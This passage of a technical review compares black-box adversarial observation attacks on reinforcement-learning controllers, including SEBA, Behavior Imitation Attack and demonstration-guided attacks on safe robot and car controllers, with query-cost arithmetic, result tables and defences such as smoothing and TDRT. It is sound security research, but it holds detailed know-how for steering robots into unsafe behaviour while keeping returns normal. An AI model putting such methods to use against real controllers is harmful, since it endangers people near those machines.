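SEBA's treatment of PA-AD is harder to follow. The paper describes PA-AD as a policy that chooses the pixel changes directly instead of leaving them to a gradient attack. That would remove PA-AD's main advantage. The paper also lists zero victim queries per attacked step for PA-AD, but counts PGD's 20 gradient steps as 20 queries. If the adapted PA-AD still took gradients through the victim at every step, its count should be above zero. If it didn't, the experiment tested a different and probably weaker attack.

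### Atari results

The order changed on Atari, where Huang, Jin and colleagues attacked Rainbow agents in three games.

| Game | No attack | SEBA | Learned adversary | Action difference, white-box | PA-AD, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 34 | 10 | 32 | 21 | 6 |
| Pong | 21 | 3 | 18 | 15 | −21 |
| Alien | 8,858 | 982 | 7,400 | 3,364 | 443 |

PA-AD was the strongest attack in all three games. In Pong, the victim lost every point under PA-AD but still won on average under SEBA. Of the two black-box attacks, SEBA was much stronger than the learned adversary. It used 80,000 environment steps and 400,000 queries, while the learned adversary used 2 million of each. The paper gives no Atari results for SimBA or Square, so it doesn't show whether SimBA would again come close to SEBA.

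The learned adversary failed in the tests by Sun and colleagues, who used a budget of 0.0002. In the Pong test here, the budget was more than 150 times as large, yet the adversary still took only three points from the victim. The two groups attacked different agents, but a larger budget alone doesn't seem to solve the problem of choosing thousands of pixels by trial and error.

The white-box action-difference attack looks weak too. It left the Pong victim with a score of 15, while in the 2021 comparison of noise and gradient attacks, one-step gradient attacks with about a quarter of this budget reduced A2C agents to −21. Rainbow agents may be more robust, or the attack may not have been as strong as it could have been.

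### Steering one joint

Huang, Jin and colleagues also tested whether they could control the victim instead of just making it fail. They chose one dimension of the action and tried to push its value into an interval covering a tenth of its range. The value fell within the interval 91% to 99% of the time under SEBA, depending on the task, compared with 37% to 77% under PGD and 53% to 85% under a white-box attack based on a critic.

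The paper does not report how often the action falls in the interval without an attack. The method is also unclear, because its objective requires the victim's action to lie in the interval, but the attacker has no gradient showing how pixels affect that action. The formula as printed also maximizes Q, which would favour perturbations that leave the victim with a high return. Yu and Sun's loss for the least preferred action has a similar gap.

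### What the counts include

The world model needs real frames, actions and rewards before it can predict anything. In the published algorithm, the attacker collects these first, but the paper doesn't state how many or whether the 160,000 environment steps include them. Twenty rounds of 5,000 critic steps account for 100,000, so the remaining 60,000 could cover the initial recording. But 160,000 is also a fifth of 800,000, so the figure may instead come from the ratio of real to predicted frames.

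The uncertainty makes little difference to the comparison of environment steps. Micheli and colleagues trained their agents on the equivalent of two hours of play, or about 108,000 decisions at 15 a second. If SEBA's total left out a recording of that size, the true total would be about 268,000 steps, still less than 7% of the learned adversary's 4 million.

The count of victim queries is less certain. If every critic step uses one real and four predicted frames, training the critic takes 500,000 queries. That leaves 300,000 for the generator's 100,000 updates, or three frames per update. The generator's loss is averaged over a batch, and the paper doesn't give the batch size, but image networks usually train on batches larger than three. Each update also changes how the generator alters frames, so the victim's earlier outputs no longer match the new altered frames. With 64 frames per update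 and a new query for each, training the generator alone would take 6.4 million queries, more than the learned adversary uses in its entire training.

### When preparation pays off

On the published counts, SEBA pays for its queries in advance, while SimBA pays at every frame. The two totals are equal after

800,000 / 400 = 2,000 attacked steps

which is two episodes if an episode lasts 1,000 decisions. Against Square, the break-even point is 800,000 / 202, or about 3,960 steps. The learned adversary's 4 million queries equal SimBA's after 10,000 steps. The table gives the total number of victim queries, in millions, for attacks of different lengths.

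| Attacked steps | SEBA | Learned adversary | SimBA | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 40.0 | 20.2 |

SimBA would need fewer queries than SEBA to ruin a single episode, but SEBA would need far fewer to disturb a robot for a day. Central differences would use SEBA's entire 800,000 queries on 19 frames.

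This calculation treats environment steps as free. Suppose instead that one environment step is as expensive as c victim queries. SEBA then breaks even with SimBA after

(800,000 + 160,000c) / 400 = 2,000 + 400c

attacked steps. In a fast simulator c may be close to zero. If c is 10, perhaps because each step runs on a physical robot, the break-even point moves to 6,000 steps. Without the world model it would be 22,000, and for the learned adversary 110,000. The world model is therefore worth having only if environment steps are expensive compared with queries.

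The calculation also assumes that the attacks do equal damage. SEBA and SimBA nearly do on these robots, but Square does less. Agents attacked with Square kept at least three quarters of their return on Walker Walk, Reacher Hard and Hopper Stand. The learned adversary was weaker than SimBA on every task, so passing 10,000 steps wouldn't by itself be a reason to prefer it.

SimBA may not need 400 queries per step either. Huang, Jin and colleagues do not show how the damage it does changes with the number of queries. If 200 were enough, SEBA would break even after 4,000 steps. SEBA's preparation could also take more than one training run, since an attacker may need several attempts to find good settings. The attacker would probably have to train again for every new victim.

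Speed may matter more than the totals. SimBA has to run its trials one after another, because each starts from the changes kept from earlier ones. If each query takes half a millisecond, 400 queries take 200 milliseconds, but a robot making 20 decisions a second has only 50 milliseconds for each decision. SEBA needs only one pass through the generator for each frame.

### The comparison with a surrogate policy

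The experiments do not include an attack through a surrogate policy, whether trained in the environment or fitted to the victim's behaviour. PGD and the action-difference attack used the victim's own gradients, so their results don't show how well such perturbations would transfer from a surrogate to the victim. SEBA may be more efficient than other attacks that query the victim or learn by trial and error, but its paper doesn't compare it with transfer attacks.

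The paper could have tested how much SEBA's critic adds with little extra work, by training an imitator on the data SEBA already collects and running PGD or the action-difference attack on it. During preparation, the attacker collects 800,000 pairs of an altered frame and the victim's action, which is the kind of data an imitator trains on. Many of these frames contain perturbations, so they would also cover inputs missing from an eavesdropper's recording. The imitator would need no rewards or critic, and an attack through it would make no further queries.

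Attacks that combine queries with a surrogate are also missing. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) describes two for image classifiers. SimBA+ uses a surrogate to decide which pixels to try first, and SimBA++ alternates between these queries and a transfer attack, which improved its success rate and query efficiency. If the same approach reduced SimBA's 400 queries per frame on robots, SEBA would have to attack more frames before it used fewer queries overall, although the surrogate would need training beforehand, which plain SimBA doesn't require.

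## Attacks built from recorded demonstrations

SEBA needs hundreds of thousands of victim queries before it can attack. Two attacks published in 2026 start from about 20 demonstrations, which are recorded episodes of an agent performing a task. Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA) uses demonstrations of behaviour the attacker wants from the victim, and also uses the victim to train the adversary. The other attack uses demonstrations of safe behaviour to work out what the victim avoids, and makes no queries before attacking.

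### Making the victim follow a demonstration

Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, designed BIA for attackers who want an agent to behave in a particular way, not just to earn a low return. Such an attacker might want a self-driving car to slow down at a certain crossing to cause congestion.

BIA trains an adversary ν as Zhang and colleagues do, with the victim π as part of its environment. The adversary and the victim together behave like a single policy:

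(π∘ν)(a | s) = Σ ν(ŝ | s) · π(a | ŝ)

where s is the true observation, ŝ is the false one, and the sum runs over all ŝ. The attacker wants this combined policy to match the demonstrated one. The adversary's reward comes from a discriminator D, which learns to tell the attacked victim from the demonstrations by maximizing

E_attacked[ log D(s, a) ] + E_demonstrated[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ]

D therefore approaches 1 for actions typical of the attacked victim and 0 for demonstrated ones. The adversary's reward, −log D(s, a), rises as the victim's behaviour becomes more like the demonstrations, from 0.11 when D is 0.9 to 1.61 when D is 0.2. Yamabe and colleagues prove that with the best possible discriminator, maximizing this reward is equivalent to minimizing the difference between the attacked victim's policy and the demonstrated one.

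In practice the two networks train together, and the attack weakens considerably if one gets too far ahead of the other. Yamabe and colleagues tried several learning rates for each network and kept the models that earned the most reward on the attacker's task. An attacker with only demonstrations would not have that reward and would have to choose between models by watching the victim.

### The victim's part in the training

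In the black-box version of BIA, the attacker sees the victim's observations and actions. In the "no-box" version, the attacker sees only the observations, and the discriminator compares pairs of successive observations instead. The name "no-box" is misleading because the victim still acts on an altered observation at every training step. Both versions therefore need one victim query per environment step during preparation, but no extra queries during the attack.

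Yamabe and colleagues report that training BIA took about 6 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, compared with 4.3 hours for the learned adversary. They do not report the training time in steps. If BIA trained for 3 million steps, as some of the victims did, a real robot making 20 decisions a second would need about 42 hours of disturbed operation.

The main tests used a simulated robot arm whose observations each contain 39 numbers. Its ten tasks form opposite pairs, such as opening and closing a window. Each victim had learned one task of a pair, and the attacker tried to make it perform the other. The attacker could change each number in the observation by at most 0.3 standard deviations.

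The table shows how often the victim completed the attacker's task in 50 episodes. The learned adversary received the attacker's task reward, which BIA does not use. Targeted PGD used the victim's gradients to bring each action as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

| Attacker's task | Random noise | Targeted PGD, white-box | Learned adversary | BIA, black-box | BIA, no-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
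| Close window | 0% | 8% | 100% | 72% | 74% |
| Open window | 0% | 8% | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Close drawer | 22% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Close faucet | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| Open faucet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| Press handle | 2% | 16% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pull handle | 0% | 6% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Lock door | 0% | 4% | 46% | 50% | 42% |
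| Unlock door | 0% | 0% | 68% | 64% | 62% |
| Average | 2% | 11% | 58% | 58% | 55% |

On average, demonstrations worked as well as a reward function written for the attacker's task. Seeing the victim's actions added little, probably because actions in these tasks have predictable results, so each action can be inferred from the next observation.

No attack did well at opening the window, drawer or faucet. An adversary can only make the victim take actions that it would take for some permitted observation, and Yamabe and colleagues suggest that the window and drawer tasks require behaviour too far from what the victim normally does. Targeted PGD has the same limit and also plans only one step at a time, which explains why it did so badly despite having the victim's gradients.

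The attack needs few demonstrations. Reducing them from 20 to 4 made almost no difference, although one was too few to cover the different starting positions. However, the demonstrations came from policies fully trained on the attacker's task. An attacker who can't perform the behaviour by hand would have to train such a policy first. BIA's training time doesn't include the environment steps this takes.

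BIA is also weak on images, for the same reason as the learned adversary. In a small maze where the victim observed its coordinates, BIA raised the score from 0.44 to 0.94, close to the demonstrator's 0.96. When the victim observed a picture of the maze instead, BIA raised the score only from 0.37 to 0.48, while PA-AD, which uses the victim's gradients, reached 0.92.

### Attacking a controller trained to be safe

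Safe reinforcement learning gives the agent a second signal, the safety cost, which counts events such as speeding. The agent is trained to maximize its return while keeping the total safety cost below a limit. An attacker can aim to raise the safety cost, which does not necessarily lower the return.

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposes one attack that maximizes the safety cost and another that maximizes the reward. The maximum-reward attack can be hard to notice because the victim keeps performing well at its task while behaving unsafely. Both attacks use the victim's critics, which an outsider rarely has.

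In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues replace those critics with models trained on demonstrations of safe behaviour. The attacker doesn't know the safety rule but has a copy of the environment and its task reward, and trains three models.

The recovered constraint, ĉ, gives each observation a score. A high score is supposed to mean that a safe agent would avoid the situation. To train it, the attacker runs an agent of their own, the learner, in the environment, and minimizes the average of

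(ĉ(o′) + 1)² over demonstrated observations and (ĉ(o′) − 1)² over the learner's observations.

This pushes the score toward −1 in states the demonstrator visits and toward +1 in states the learner visits. A learner trained to maximize reward without being given the speed limit will tend to speed, so fast states should receive high scores.

The learner then trains on the task reward while treating log(1 + max(0, ĉ)) as a safety cost, which discourages it from entering high-scoring states. The attacker repeats the cycle once, then uses the learner's policy as the surrogate, π_S.

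The dynamics model, f, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. It trains only on the demonstrations, by minimizing the squared prediction error.

The constraint ĉ measures how far a situation differs from the demonstrations, not how dangerous it is. A learner with little training is also clumsy, so ĉ may partly detect clumsiness. To check, Fan and colleagues retrained the constraint with the demonstrator and learner labels shuffled. With perturbations computed from the victim's own gradients, the original constraint led to 1.4 to 4.6 times as much safety cost as the shuffled versions on the four tasks tested.

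It is less clear why the surrogate resembles the victim. The surrogate trains for only 12,000 environment steps, whereas PPO agents usually need millions. Fan and colleagues also report that the surrogate's errors grow when they add noise to the demonstrations, so it may learn from the demonstrated actions in a way the method section doesn't describe.

### The gradient through all three models

At each step, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximizes

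ĉ( f( o, π_S(o + δ) ) )

The surrogate chooses an action from the altered observation, the dynamics model predicts where that action leads, and the constraint scores the result. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the altered observation u = o + δ is a product of three factors:

∇ᵤ = J_πᵀ · J_fᵀ · ∇ĉ

J_π measures how fast the surrogate's action changes with the observation, J_f how fast the predicted next observation changes with the action, and ∇ĉ how fast the score changes with the predicted observation.

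Suppose a car's observation is a single number, its speed, and its action is a single number, the throttle. Raising the reported speed by 1 makes the surrogate reduce the throttle by 0.5, one unit of throttle adds 0.2 to the next speed, and each unit of speed adds 3 to the constraint score. For the surrogate, raising the reported speed by 1 therefore changes the constraint score by −0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = −0.3. The attacker wants a higher score, so it lowers the reported speed, and the victim accelerates if it responds as the surrogate does.

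The dynamics model always receives the true observation o, so δ can affect the score only by changing the action. SEBA's critic lacks this property.

The attack takes 25 projected gradient steps of size 0.05ε, all computed on the attacker's own small networks, and the victim receives only the final observation. Because the objective covers only the next step, the attack can't plan a sequence of individually harmless moves that ends in an accident.

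### What the preparation costs

For each of four simulated tasks, the attacker used 20 demonstrations of 300 steps, or 6,000 transitions. The learner's two rounds took 6,000 environment steps each, or 12,000 in total. At 20 decisions a second, the recordings would last five minutes and the learner's practice would last ten minutes.

Fan and colleagues count no victim queries because the attacker never chooses the victim's input during preparation, but the recordings still contain the victim's responses. Under the counting method used for the eavesdropping imitators, a recording of the victim adds 6,000 to both preparation counts, bringing them to 18,000 environment steps and 6,000 passive queries. The attack needs no extra queries per attacked step.

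This is far less than SEBA's 160,000 environment steps, but SEBA attacks controllers that take images as input, while none of the simulated victims in Fan and colleagues' tests uses raw camera images.

### Results in simulation

The four tasks involve a simulated car or drone. Each step adds 1 to the safety cost if the agent is beyond a side boundary in the Circle tasks, or outside a corridor or above a speed limit in the Run tasks. A fifth task uses the driving simulator MetaDrive, where the cost is the number of steps above 10 km/h. The table gives the average safety cost per episode at the smallest and largest budgets.

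| Task | Budgets (ε) | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.05 to 0.20 | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | 0.003 to 0.007 | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

At the largest budget, the Run victims broke a safety rule in about 85% of the 300 steps. On MetaDrive, the attack caused only about 12 steps of speeding in an episode of up to 1,001 steps.

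The attack produced more safety cost than every random perturbation in 12 of 15 conditions (five tasks with three budgets each). In 7 of those 12, it also beat both of Liu and colleagues' critic-based attacks, despite having far less access. Three of the 7 are the MetaDrive conditions, where a speed filter adjusts the victim's actions. The critic-based attacks did not take their gradients through that filter, which may have weakened them.

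The choice of budgets also affects these counts. Fan and colleagues show DroneCircle only at budgets where the total safety cost still rises. Above ε = 0.05, the drone fails so early that it has fewer steps in which to break the rule, so a more destructive attack can look weaker when measured by total safety cost. At ε = 0.20, 94% of episodes ended early, and the safety cost per step was almost three times that at ε = 0.01.

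An agent's return is an unreliable sign of an attack. On MetaDrive, the return stayed between 247 and 256 under attack, compared with 256.5 without one. On DroneRun, increasing the attack's budget raised the safety cost and also raised the return from 829 to 964. But the undisturbed drone earned 1,137, so an operator who knew its normal return could have noticed the attack.

### Why it failed on CarRun and DroneRun

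Random noise did more damage in three conditions: CarRun at ε = 0.05, and DroneRun at ε = 0.05 and 0.10. The next table separates the possible causes at ε = 0.10. "Shuffled" and "victim's gradients" both take gradients through the victim itself, but "shuffled" replaces the real constraint with a shuffled one.

| Task | Uniform noise | Attack through surrogate | Shuffled | Victim's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
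| CarCircle | 39.1 | 96.8 | 52.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 34.0 | 58.5 | 49.8 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 11.7 | 43.2 | 14.9 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 128.8 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 267.1 |

On DroneRun, the constraint produced twice as much safety cost as noise did when the attack used the victim's gradients, but half as much as noise when it used the surrogate's. The perturbations computed on the surrogate evidently did not transfer at this budget, although the attack succeeded at ε = 0.20.

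On CarRun, the weak point was probably the constraint, since the real one did only 1.4 times as much damage as the shuffled ones. Fan and colleagues point out that violations are very rare in this task. Only 0.04% to 0.06% of the held-out steps, about three in 6,000, had any safety cost, so there were almost no examples of what the constraint was supposed to detect.

They also tried three simpler scores that measure only distance from the demonstrations and need no learner trajectories. The recovered constraint beat the best of them in 9 of 12 conditions, and the exceptions were the same three failures. At ε = 0.10 on CarCircle, the best simple score still produced a safety cost of 62.6, well above noise. But these tests still used the surrogate trained in the environment, so they don't show what an attacker with only recordings could do.

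### Demonstrations from another policy

The attacker may not need recordings of the victim. Fan and colleagues paired independently trained policies for the same task, built all three models from one policy's demonstrations, and used them to attack the other. Across 11 pairs and three budgets, the resulting safety cost was a median of 1.03 times the safety cost when the models were built from the victim's own demonstrations.

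Results vary widely around the median. The attack failed on two CarRun victims when it used their own demonstrations, producing safety costs of 4.9 and 0.0 at ε = 0.10. When it used each other's demonstrations, the safety costs rose to 102.4 and 129.8. An attacker whose constraint fails to train can therefore try another set of recordings. On DroneRun, swapping demonstrations failed in one direction for one pair of victims.

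The attack was also less effective against these victims. Built from their own demonstrations, it beat random noise in 19 of 33 conditions (58%), compared with 80% in the main tests. Built from the other policy's demonstrations, it beat noise in 25 of 33.

The attacker therefore seems to learn more about the task than about the victim from the demonstrations, which makes the attack harder to prevent. An operator can keep a controller's own logs secret, but any published recording of a safe controller doing the same job might work just as well.

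### What losing the victim's gradients costs on a real robot

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The robot's policy receives its speed, its turning rate and 128 numbers from an encoder that compresses the camera image. Each run lasted up to 300 steps and ended early if the robot left the track. The safety cost is the percentage of steps on which the robot broke a speed or turning limit, with every step lost after an exit also counted as a violation.

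The standard attack for comparison, MAD-MSE-PGD, changes the victim's action as much as possible. The table gives the results at ε = 0.1.

| Attack | Gradients or critic from | Runs that left the track | Mean safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | – | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Standard objective | victim | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Standard objective | surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
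| Constraint objective | victim | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |
| Constraint objective | surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Maximum cost | victim's critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |

Attacks using the two objectives did equal damage when they had the victim's gradients. Using the surrogate's gradients instead reduced the damage by 49.2 percentage points for the standard objective (p = 0.005) and by 16.8 for the constraint objective (p = 0.24). Random noise had no visible effect.

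One possible reason for the difference is that the constraint objective always steers toward the same kinds of dangerous situation, so its effects may add up from step to step while its errors partly cancel. An action that merely differs from the victim's usual choice may point left at one step and right at the next.

The samples are too small to measure the loss precisely. Each attack with the victim's gradients had only five runs, and a robot that leaves the track 60% of the time would leave it in all five runs about 8% of the time. For the constraint objective, the p-value of 0.24 means that chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time if the gradients made no difference, which does not rule out a loss. Fan and colleagues also did not test whether one objective lost significantly more than the other.

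The evidence for a difference between objectives is stronger. Through the surrogate, the constraint objective produced a higher safety cost than both the standard objective (p = 0.007) and a variant that maximizes the change in the action probabilities (p = 0.004). The runs came from four sessions on two days and did not alternate between attacks, so changes in the robot or the room could have affected the pooled figures. But the constraint objective also produced a higher safety cost in all four within-session comparisons.

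The loss from using a surrogate varied across the simulated tasks. At ε = 0.10, it reduced the safety cost caused by the constraint-objective attack by 4% on CarCircle, 17% on CarRun, 37% on DroneCircle and 75% on DroneRun.

### Defences and their price

Both papers tested adversarial training, which exposes the victim to attacks as it learns, and smoothing, which penalizes it for acting differently when its observation changes slightly. Yamabe and colleagues also developed a version of smoothing that weakens over the course of an episode, time-discounted robust training (TDRT). It adds the penalty

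λ · Σ γᵗ · max KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) )

KL measures the difference between the victim's action probabilities at s and at ŝ, and the maximum is over the permitted false observations. The weight γᵗ shrinks as the time step t increases. Yamabe and colleagues prove an upper bound on the attacker's gain in which changes in behaviour at step t have the same weight, whatever the attacker's goal.

The table averages the results over the ten robot-arm tasks, using the highest reward that any of the tested attacks obtained.

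| Training | Victim's reward without attack | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 4,545 | 3,234 |
| Adversarial training (ATLA-PPO) | 4,543 | 2,860 |
| Smoothing (SA-PPO) | 3,510 | 765 |
| TDRT | 4,244 | 1,500 |

Adversarial training did not reduce the victim's normal performance, but it gave little protection, probably because the victim had trained against an adversary with a different goal. Smoothing was much more effective but reduced normal performance by 23%, whereas TDRT reduced it by only 7%.

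TDRT's protection was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. On the drawer-closing task, the attacker earned a reward of 4,860, slightly more than against an unprotected victim. On the handle-pressing task, the summary gives the strongest attack's reward as 1,928, but the full results list 4,067 for the learned adversary. On the other eight tasks, TDRT protected the victim about as well as ordinary smoothing. Drawer closing was hard to defend with either method, since ordinary smoothing stopped the attack only at settings that cut the victim's reward by more than half.

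The shrinking weight may also create a weakness. If γ is 0.99, the penalty at step 300 has only 5% of its original weight, so an attacker who waits until late in a long episode might face a much less protected victim. The tests included no attack designed to wait.

Fan and colleagues tested defended controllers that Liu and colleagues had released. The table gives the safety cost at ε = 0.10. The three forms of smoothing differ in how they choose the false observations during training.

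| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against maximum-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Against maximum-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With uniform noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothing, KL | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothing, KL with maximum cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothing, KL with maximum reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

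Smoothing again worked best. Its strongest form limited the safety cost on CarCircle to 7.5 even when the attacker had the victim's gradients, so it did more than prevent attacks from transferring. But smoothing again greatly reduced the normal return. On DroneRun, the return fell from 1,137 to 553, and Fan and colleagues excluded one variant because its return was close to zero.

Adversarial training seemed to make the DroneRun victims more vulnerable, but this may be mainly because the surrogate's perturbations transferred badly to the undefended drone. Each task and defence also had only one trained controller, so another training run could give a different result.

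A less demanding defence in one task was to drive with a larger safety margin. CarRun controllers trained with a different algorithm, FOCOPS, drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less return. Their safety cost was zero at ε = 0.10 or below, and between 29 and 68 at ε = 0.20, compared with 257 for the standard controller.

Altering the published demonstrations was less reliable. Fan and colleagues added noise to them or replaced some episodes with random behaviour. This reduced the attack's safety cost in 14 of 15 DroneCircle conditions, but an agent trained to imitate the altered recordings earned at most 387, compared with 740 for one trained on the originals. On DroneRun, the same changes made the attack up to 25 times more damaging. An attacker could also avoid the altered recordings by using demonstrations from another source.

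### What the attacker still needs

An attacker who uses safe demonstrations doesn't need the victim's cooperation, but does need an environment that matches the victim's and supplies the task reward. Without that environment, the learner can't generate the trajectories it must contrast with the demonstrations to learn the constraint, so the attacker can't build a surrogate. Fan and colleagues leave transfer between mismatched environments to future work. The match is exact for a simulated car, but an attack on a factory robot would require an accurate simulator or a second robot. The 12,000 steps in the simulated tasks don't include the work of building either.

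The attacker also has to read and alter the victim's observation at every step, in the format the policy receives. On the wheeled robot, this means changing the 130 numbers after the encoder has processed the camera image. Fan and colleagues describe this as a compromised perception system and did not try to deceive the camera. An attacker with that much access may also be able to copy the policy's parameters.
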